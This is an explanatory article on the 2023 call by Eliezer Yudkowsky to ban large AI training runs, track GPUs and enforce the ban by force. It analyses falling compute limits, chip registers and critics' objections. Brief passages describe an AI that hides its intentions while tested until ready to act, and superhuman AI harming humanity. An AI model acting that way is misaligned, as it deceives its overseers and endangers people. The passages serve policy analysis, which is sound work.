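# The 2023 call to track all GPUs and enforce a ban on large AI training runs by force

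## The TIME essay of March 2023 and the terms it uses

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky asked the world's governments to stop all large-scale AI training indefinitely, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, track every graphics processor sold, and be ready to destroy a data center that broke the ban by airstrike. He asked for this because he expects AI smarter than people to kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it under present conditions.

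TIME introduced Yudkowsky as a decision theorist (someone who studies how an agent ought to choose) who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He had worked since 2001 on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers want it to pursue. He never attended high school or college. His reputation came from two decades of writing, much of it on LessWrong, the web forum he founded in 2009. It also came from academics who drew on that writing, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

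OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, in mid-March, shortly before the essay. On the day of the essay, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. (The letter's page is dated 22 March, and the letter was still under embargo when people began sharing it.) Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

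Yudkowsky did not sign the institute's letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that they were "asking for too little to solve it". They were closer on tracking computing power. The letter, though more moderate, already requested "oversight and tracking" of capable AI systems and of "large pools of computational capability", which complicates any claim that Yudkowsky put the idea into circulation.

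### Chips, clusters and training runs

A language model such as GPT-4 consists mostly of a huge collection of numbers. A training run is the process that sets them. A program feeds text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over a large part of the written internet. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done at the same time.

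That suits the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers built GPUs to draw images on screens, and gamers still buy them for that. The chips that train large models are a specialized kind, which Nvidia and a few other companies make for data centers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, list what marks out such an AI chip: support for the short number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and very fast memory. (Google's TPUs do the same job and are not GPUs in the strict sense. Yudkowsky's argument applies to them just as well, whatever his wording.)

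One chip is far too slow, so developers connect thousands of them into a GPU cluster. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and the network between them accounts for about 17% of the hardware and energy cost of a training run on average (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*). The leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, held 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, which Pilz and colleagues estimate is as much as 250,000 households use.

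Compute is the field's word for the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to mix up.) The research group Epoch AI works out the size of a training run from the hardware where it can:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization

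GPT-4 is rumored to have been trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or about 8.2 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but chips in large runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of their peak because they wait on memory and the network. This share is called utilization. At a utilization of about a third, the run would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's table of large models. A single A100 would have needed about 6,500 years to do the same computation.

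By later standards the run was small. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could by December 2025 do 23 runs of that size every month. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. (An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, and "H100-equivalent" has become the usual unit for comparing sites that use different chips.)

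None of these totals is exact. Developers often publish too little to calculate a model's training compute from its hardware. In those cases, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI labels even the GPT-4 figure as low-precision. Outsiders can tell a very large run from a small one, but they could not say with confidence whether a given run was just under a legal limit.

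The Future of Life Institute gave the usual reason for regulating compute, rather than what a model can do, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published two days after the letter. The Institute wrote that most researchers agree the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Another advantage of regulating compute is that it comes from physical machines. But as methods improve, a trend called algorithmic efficiency, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold gradually allows models as capable as those it used to block.

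A ban on training runs is different from a ban on clusters, as the costs of GPT-4 show. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train it cost $800 million to buy, while the run itself cost about $40 million, including electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The hardware kept most of its value and could be used for another run.

### The argument for a ban

Yudkowsky begins with his concern about what happens once AI is smarter than people, whereas the institute had worried about AI that competes with people at ordinary tasks. He thinks nobody can calculate in advance where the critical points lie, so a lab might pass one without noticing. If someone builds a smarter-than-human AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", he expects literally everyone to die.

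Yudkowsky argues that an AI without concern for human life would treat people as raw material, even if it did not hate them. Training produces what he calls "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", and nobody knows how to put that concern into them. He argues that the AI would not stay inside a computer for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order for customers who email them a DNA sequence. He compares the conflict between humans and the AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program that no human player can beat.

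Everything else depends on this step, and in the space of a magazine essay he mostly asserts it. The comparisons convey how lopsided a conflict would be, but they do not show that training will fail to instill the right goals. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in a 2025 book. According to a Lawfare article, the book's central thesis "remains unproven" because it depends on open questions.

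He notes that more than sixty years passed between the first work on artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and guesses by analogy that making superhuman AI safe, in the modest sense that it does not kill everyone, could well take at least half as long. The exact number matters little, because any figure far above six months would make the pause that the institute had asked for too short, and if nobody knows the figure, a ban cannot sensibly have an end date. He also sees no sign that the labs were using their time well. OpenAI planned to have some future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, by his account, had no plan at all.

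Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky argues that with superhuman AI the first serious failure is also the last, and "you do not get to learn from your mistakes". This may be the essay's most consequential claim for policy, because it rules out the usual approach of letting companies build a product, watching for harm and then regulating. A reader who shares many of his worries could still disagree here, since failures in weaker systems might teach engineers what they need to know before dangerous systems arrive. Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that some of the ideas that seem to work on weaker systems would fail on much stronger ones, and that an AI that knows it is being tested may hide its intentions until it is ready to act. Neither side can settle the question by experiment without building a superhuman AI.

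Yudkowsky reports that many researchers think the field is heading for catastrophe and say so more readily in private than in public. He says they carry on because each expects others to do so anyway. The Future of Life Institute similarly believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to compete. Yudkowsky concludes that the rest of humanity has to step in. In 2026 he argued that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the company, its owners would replace him, and that if one AI company went under, its rivals would buy its chips.

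### The demands

The policy itself takes up three paragraphs near the end of the TIME essay. Yudkowsky asks for:

1. A moratorium on new large training runs that is "indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or militaries. He would consider letting through AI that learns only to solve problems in biology, without text from the internet, but would drop even that if it complicated matters.
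2. The shutdown of all large GPU clusters and all large training runs.
3. A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms".
4. Immediate agreements between countries, so that the forbidden work does not simply move abroad.
5. "Track all GPUs sold."
6. Force against a country outside the agreement. If intelligence services find such a country building a GPU cluster, the others should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
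7. A new order of priorities in diplomacy. Governments should not frame any of this as a contest of national interests. They should openly rank the prevention of extinction by AI above the prevention of a full nuclear exchange, and make it known that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Most of this follows fairly directly from the argument. Because nobody can locate the threshold, the ban covers large runs in general, including many that would have done no harm. Because a single builder anywhere is enough to kill everyone, the ban must also apply in states that never agreed to it, and "rogue" in the sixth demand refers mainly to a data center in such a state. Yudkowsky states the demand for tracking in four words and doesn't explain it. Tracking does not reduce the danger by itself, but without knowing where the chips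 are, it would be hard to enforce a limit on training runs or choose a target for an airstrike.

He gives no figure for the ceiling and does not say how large a "large" run or cluster is, whereas the institute had named GPT-4 as its yardstick. He also names no agency to do the tracking and no body to decide on a strike. It is unclear whether a cluster that only runs finished models for customers would have to close. He describes the clusters as the places "where the most powerful AIs are refined", which suggests that he had training in mind, but the same machines can both train and run models.

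Somebody also seems to have shortened one sentence after publication. Readers who quoted the essay when it came out gave it as "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries", but later copies have "No exceptions for governments and militaries". The meaning hardly changes, since the first demand already rules out all exceptions.

Haste may explain some of the gaps. Yudkowsky wrote on 13 April 2026 that TIME had given him one day to write the piece, because otherwise it would not have been topical. This is his recollection three years later, but it fits the article's timestamp of 6:01 p.m. Eastern time on the day the letter came out. He does not blame haste for the airstrike sentence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says he thought he was putting that part "quite carefully" and that he meant states using force to protect a ban already in place.

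Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the policy. In the essay he wrote that he and his partner would greet such a change as a miracle, and in a note of 31 March 2023 he called it a last resort that he did not believe humanity really had. He wrote that a coalition of nuclear powers could decide to do it and that people might then live, but he expected "that we all die."

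## An indefinite ban and a falling limit on training compute

Yudkowsky gave no condition for lifting his indefinite ban. The closest he came in TIME was writing that surviving a superhuman AI would require new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI. A ban on large training runs would give people more time to look for those insights.

In his note of 31 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that the ban has to bind countries that never sign it, because a plan that needed every country's signature would be impossible. He imagined a coalition of nuclear powers that follows the ban and imposes it on all other countries, and he used Russia as his example of a country that refuses.

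The ban would have to cover militaries too, partly for diplomatic reasons. He argued that if the United States moves first, China needs to see that the Americans are trying to prevent a technology that "can have no true owner", not seeking an advantage. An American ban that exempted the Pentagon would look very much like an attempt to gain one, since it would close the civilian labs and leave the armed forces with the best AI in the country. China would then have every reason to exempt its own forces.

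Yudkowsky would have allowed one exception, AI for biology, only if it stopped short of talking or planning, and he was ready to drop the exception if it complicated matters. He doesn't say how it might, but the problem would probably be verification. Inspectors can check a limit on size from the number of chips and the hours they ran. To check an exception for biology, they would also have to know what data went into the run and whether the system had begun to plan. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, makes room for some narrow training runs in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He adds that monitors would then have to verify that the chips run only approved work. On Yudkowsky's premises, one disguised run could kill everyone, so no number of new drugs would justify the exception. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller would keep it and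 probably add others.

### Why the limit has to fall

A fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithmic efficiency rises: researchers design better networks, clean up the training text, and work out how large a model to train on how much data. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If g is 3, a capability that takes 9 units of compute this year takes 3 units next year and 1 the year after. A run of C FLOP in year t is then worth C × gᵗ FLOP by the methods of year 0. To hold capability constant, governments have to hold this product constant, so a limit that starts at C₀ has to follow

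C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

The standard estimate of g comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

Suppose that in March 2023 governments had frozen training runs at the size of GPT-4's, and that researchers had carried on as they did. At this rate, a run of that size in December 2026 would be worth one almost 50 times larger by 2023 methods. (A fixed limit would still have slowed things down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, and a freeze would have ended that growth.)

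Now let the limit fall from 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in MIRI's later treaty draft. After five years it is down about 180-fold, to 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilization does about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Sixteen of them, which fit in two ordinary servers, do about 2 × 10²³. At the start they could not break the limit in a year of running. After about 19 months they could, and after a little over four years a single H100 could. In general, a machine that does M FLOP a year catches up with the limit after

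t = ln(C₀ / M) / ln g

years. The logarithm means that a more generous limit buys little time: starting ten times higher delays the crossing by only 2.2 years at this rate. It also means that starting lower brings the crossing forward.

Better chips make the limit harder to enforce. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, on top of a roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (g). The efficiency gain alone would have cut a training job that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 to only about 1,000 in 2024. Monitors therefore have to watch more and more hardware over time, or watch a great deal of it from the start.

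The scheme is even harder to sustain if making superhuman AI safe takes thirty years or more, as Yudkowsky guesses. Thirty years at a g of 2.8 would lower the limit to about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The trend must stop before that, because nobody can train a capable model with so little computation, but the minimum is unknown. If one gaming computer turns out to be enough to train a dangerous model, no limit on compute can work. Barnett gives nearly the same example of when this kind of governance fails.

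### How fast the methods improve

Most estimates since 2024 are higher, and they vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and said his numbers might change from day to day. His guess covers post-training, the stage in which developers train a model on particular tasks after it has learned from bulk text. The 2024 study covered only the earlier stage.

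The data behind all this are poor. Many training totals are rough estimates, and models reach top scores on any given test within a few years, so researchers have few points for fitting a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a warning that one careless comparison would put progress at a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. Epoch AI's more careful analysis, based on an index that combines many tests, gives a factor of about 6.

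The relevant rate for a falling limit is catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate from models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. One LessWrong commenter thought the estimate was too high, but that 3-fold was too low because the older method misses post-training and distillation.

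Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, can save a lot of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. It's unclear how much of this saving would remain under a ban. Existing models could still serve as teachers up to roughly their own level, but there is no teacher for a capability that no model has reached. A value of g that relies heavily on distillation is therefore probably too high for the systems that Yudkowsky fears most.

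The table applies the formula to a range of estimates, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP.

| g per year | Source | Limit after five years (FLOP) | 16 H100s can break it after | One H100 can break it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Epoch AI, 2024 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI, index of many tests | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 11 months | 2.4 years |
| 10 | Ho, best guess | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 8 months | 1.9 years |
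| 20 | MIRI, expectation for 2026 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 6 months | 1.5 years |

The newest work has not narrowed the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3 for the first stage of training and of 3.5 and 10 for the whole process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four studies and gets about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight in that average goes to a study of the compute needed to run a model, so the average is only a rough guide to training.

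One serious reason to think g would be lower under a ban is that newer kinds of network seem to save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found this when they retrained old and new designs at several sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the trend gives a gain of over 20,000-fold, though that is about five orders of magnitude beyond most of the experiments. If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of inventions came from a few inventions and ever larger runs. Progress is slower for small models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach studied a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest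 GPT-2 as fast as possible, and put the gain at 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold with better data. At 1.6-fold a year, sixteen H100s would need 3.4 years to catch up with the limit, and a single H100 would need more than nine.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version. Let A stand for the quality of the methods and T for training compute, and suppose that capability equals min(A, T) × T. Better methods then help only until A reaches T. Past that point capability stays at T², so a fixed limit on compute would cap capability permanently. But they also point out that researchers may have favored methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. Under a lasting limit, researchers would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university labs with few chips already do to some extent. Nobody has tested this at scale. A government that set the limit by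 assuming the slow rate might discover its mistake only after someone had legally trained a dangerous model.

### Why falling prices are a poor guide

The price of using AI is public and falling fast, but it may be a poor guide to g. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given test score has dropped 13-fold a year. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science test, and a model released less than 18 months later did it for a few hundredths of a cent. If g were 13, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be within reach of sixteen H100s in about seven months.

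But these are prices for running a finished model. They also fall when chips get cheaper or competitors cut their margins, and neither changes how much compute training takes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes both effects by looking only at models that anyone can download and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. After these adjustments, prices still fall about threefold a year.

Worse, a price can fall because developers use more training compute. A company that expects millions of users can train a small model for much longer than usual, so that it matches a bigger one but costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for running a model tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A regulator who took the lower price as a sign of a higher g would get the direction of the change in training compute wrong.

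The price trend depends on what is measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected more than 21,000 posted prices and found that the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year, while the price of a given level of quality roughly halved. The price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models produce much more text before answering.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

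When Yudkowsky wrote, the size of a training run was a fair guide to how capable the resulting model would be. This changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program strengthens whatever led to good answers. The models also work through a problem at length before they answer, which uses extra compute every time someone runs them. Epoch AI found that after that release, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

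Reinforcement learning is still training, so a limit can cover it if the law counts every stage. Its share of the total may be large. In the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to spend on it rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, though these models are tiny and the trend may not continue. Even when every stage is counted, a model trained with more compute can be less capable. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. A law that ranked the two by FLOP would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more dangerous.

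A limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute a model uses while it runs. Barnett accepts that governments might have to monitor this use as well if longer thinking makes a permitted model dangerous. He adds that a dangerous amount of thinking may require so many chips that it could happen only in large data centers, which inspectors would already be watching. Those inspections would not catch a model that is dangerous on a handful of chips. He says a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run.

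A limit on each training run also leaves most research unrestricted. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used the rest. Thousands of small runs can each stay under the limit and together produce the methods that make a lower limit necessary.

### Restricting the research itself

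Yudkowsky asked governments to lower the limit on training compute as methods improved, but he did not ask them to stop the research that improves those methods. If that research continued freely, the limit would have to fall to the compute of a few servers within a few years on any of these estimates. Governments would then have to enforce it in ordinary offices and university departments, so a ban that restricts only compute could not last indefinitely.

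Barnett concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would restrict work that makes AI more capable in general or that lets people train one model across many scattered clusters. To enforce this, governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks enforcement would be easier because few people can advance the leading methods, so a state that recruited them for a secret project might reveal it by doing so. But researchers could move to a country that does not cooperate.

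This demands much more than a limit on hardware. A few factories make the chips, but a better training method may be a page of mathematics that its author can email to anyone. No government can take the method back once it has spread, and Barnett lists continued algorithmic progress among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse.

The plan also assumes that people do the research, but AI models are taking over more of it. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison at Anthropic in which an AI model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. If governments let existing models keep running, as Barnett's plan does, those models could go on improving the methods, and governments could not interview them as they could human researchers. It is unclear how far the models would get with a fixed stock of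 chips. Tadepalli's simulations produce self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability, and his model leaves out any shortage of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

### The case that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, and she has a point about alignment research. Engineers improve complex systems by trying them and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which in her view developers could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had nothing like a general AI to study and worked mostly on theory, little of which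 proved useful later. MIRI, the leader in that work, has since said its efforts failed.

Yudkowsky's argument that nobody would survive the first serious failure explains why he distrusts trial and error, but it doesn't show that researchers would make progress during a ban, and MIRI's own record gives little reason to expect it. One part of the objection is weaker now, because a ban that began in December 2026 and let people run existing models would leave researchers with systems far stronger than GPT-4. They still could not test new training methods on new large models, and most alignment methods are training methods. Restrictions on research would make this worse. Belrose thinks alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, and if she is right, a ban on capability research would also stop much alignment research.

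She next argues that when a pause ended, developers could use all the computing power that had become affordable during it at once, and AI might jump ahead too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar of GPU buys doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. She did not include better methods in this calculation. If research also continued at a g of 2.8, the jump after ten years would be roughly 500,000-fold.

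An indefinite ban avoids the jump for as long as it lasts. The danger is that it collapses, or that a later government lifts it in a hurry, and the jump gets bigger the longer the ban has lasted. Yudkowsky did not ask anyone to stop designing or making better chips. Restricting research would leave fewer unused methods when the ban ended, and limiting chip production would leave less hardware. Either measure would make the ban safer to end but harder to get adopted.

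Belrose also expected a pause to benefit those who ignored it. Countries outside the pause would attract the least cautious researchers, and illegal labs in countries that joined would rent computers abroad. This problem gets worse as the limit falls. If the first dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, a government would need about 80,000 H100s to train it in secret within a year. Five years later, at a g of 2.8, it would need about 440.

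Barnett concedes that governments that see a ban coming might stockpile chips, and that they might refuse to open military sites, so that even a government that complied could not prove it. He replies that countries can check on one another while the chips are still concentrated in a few large data centers, and that they should start before this changes. A secret project would also have to do without the customers who now pay for AI development. That would slow the project down, but a rich state could afford it, and Belrose doubted that the major powers would ever give up such large economic and military advantages.

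She also thought that even if a worldwide pause worked, the global authority needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right. The falling limit strengthens this worry, because an authority that began by inspecting a few hundred data centers would eventually have to inspect almost any room with a computer in it. Yudkowsky would presumably accept much intrusion to prevent extinction. For anyone less certain of extinction, how much to accept depends heavily on how fast g turns out to be and whether governments could slow it.

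## What tracking every GPU sold would take

The phrase "track all GPUs sold" leaves open which GPUs Yudkowsky meant, who would track them and how. The practical reading is that governments should track AI chips. Taken literally, the demand covers most devices with a screen. Every smartphone contains a small GPU, and manufacturers ship about a billion phones a year. They also ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year for desktop computers, mostly to gamers. Some people use gaming cards for AI work, but these cards have much less memory than AI chips and lack the fast links that let thousands of chips share one training run. Tracking every gaming card would be expensive and prevent very little, at least while dangerous runs need large clusters. MIRI's 2025 treaty draft doesn't attempt it, and exempts any group of chips equivalent to sixteen H100s or less.

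Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Newer chips are much faster, so a total in H100-equivalents is more informative than a plain count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, companies would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents that year, bringing the total to a little over 50 million.

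These figures are much too rough to serve as a register. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Even for Nvidia, the company outsiders know best, Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs for the period in which Huang reported 3 million. The difference is about 460,000 chips, more than twice the number in the leading cluster of March 2025.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

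Registration would start at the factory, which would give each chip an identity and report it. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so the better method is to put a secret key inside the chip, which lets it answer a mathematical challenge that no other chip can. The agency would also have to define what counts as one chip. Huang actually spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. If companies used different conventions, one could honestly report twice as many chips as another for the same number of packages.

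The chip then goes to a company that builds it into a server. By one 2023 estimate, servers that Nvidia assembled itself brought in about 20% of its data center revenue, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro built most of the rest. So the record has to pass between companies, often across a border, before any AI developer is involved. The standard bookkeeping solution is to have both seller and buyer report every transfer and to investigate any mismatch.

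Chips are hard to track between delivery and installation because they sit unpowered in warehouses and shipping containers, where they can't respond to remote checks. Epoch AI guesses that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. So roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity may be waiting to be installed at any moment. For months, inspectors would be unable to distinguish a missing chip from one whose installation was late.

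Once a chip is running, its owner would confirm its location at intervals and report any move or sale. Old chips are a problem of their own. Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years, and companies that replace their chips may sell them to smaller buyers whom nobody has vetted. Others break down and go back to the manufacturer. An agency that accepted the word "scrapped" without proof would give every smuggler an excuse, so it would need the dead chip itself or a witness to its destruction. (The researcher Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design for monitoring training runs also depends on knowing who owns each chip.)

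### Why new chips are easier to follow than old ones

All of this is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the leading designs, including those of Nvidia's main American competitors. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and no other company sells the most advanced kind. An agency with inspectors at a few dozen sites could see almost every leading AI chip when it is made.

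The body keeping the register could also check the factories' reports against those of their suppliers. An H100 needs 80 gigabytes of a special fast memory that only three companies make in quantity. If they delivered enough for 1.2 million chips and the register shows 1 million, the factories or their suppliers would have to explain the difference. To hide production, several companies would have to falsify their records at once.

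China is the main gap. Huawei designs its own AI chips and has them made in China, partly on imported machines it already has access to, so inspectors at TSMC would never see them. The quantities are modest so far. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. But a register that leaves out Chinese factories would encourage China to build more of them, and only the Chinese government can let inspectors in.

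Chips sold before the register began have no such starting point, so investigators have to work backward from old invoices and customs records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives this job to intelligence and police agencies. Much of it would be easy, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and their data centers are hard to hide. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, was spread across smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms, universities and other owners.

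Monitoring only large data centers would also miss many GPUs. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the sixty-odd largest sites, finished or under construction in July 2026, total about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the deployed total. The comparison is loose because some of those sites weren't running yet, but most of the world's AI compute is evidently in smaller sites.

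Registering every GPU would be harder now than when Yudkowsky called for it in 2023. In the year to January 2023, just before his essay, Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from AI computing hardware and related products. Over the next 33 months it earned about $252 billion. A register begun at the time of the essay would have missed only a small part of today's stock, but regulators starting now would have to find tens of millions of H100-equivalents. While sales grow, new registered chips quickly outnumber the old unregistered ones. If a ban on training caused sales to collapse, the unregistered chips would remain a large share of the total until they wore out.

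### What one percent is worth

Suppose the register is very good, and of ten million H100s it accounts for all but 1%. That leaves 100,000 missing. An H100 has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and half that, about 10¹⁵, with the 16-bit numbers long standard in training. At 40% utilization the missing chips could do

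100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty draft, would take them about seven hours. They could repeat GPT-4's training in six days. Using 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would halve both times.

The example assumes that one party holds all the missing chips and has connected them. In practice many would be broken, miscounted or scattered among unrelated buyers, and 100,000 unconnected chips are no use for a large training run. A cheater would also need network equipment, a building and electricity, but wouldn't need all 100,000 chips.

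Inspectors can test the register by picking entries at random and asking to see the chips. If a share p of the chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires about 3/p checks. The table applies this to ten million registered chips and also lists running times and the power the missing chips would draw. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips.

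| Missing H100s | Share missing | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Power | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 7 hours | 9.5 months | 140 megawatts | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3 days | 8 years | 14 megawatts | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 29 days | 79 years | 1.4 megawatts | 30,000 |

Three hundred checks would take a small team a few weeks, so a large gap in the register would soon be found. Thirty thousand checks would take much more work, and a real register would also contain thousands of innocent errors that look like theft until somebody investigates them. Yet 1,000 chips are enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. How well a register can enforce a ban therefore depends heavily on the limit. It could work fairly well against secret runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, but would probably work poorly at 10²⁴. Random checks also can't find chips that were never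 registered.

### Smuggling and the American bills

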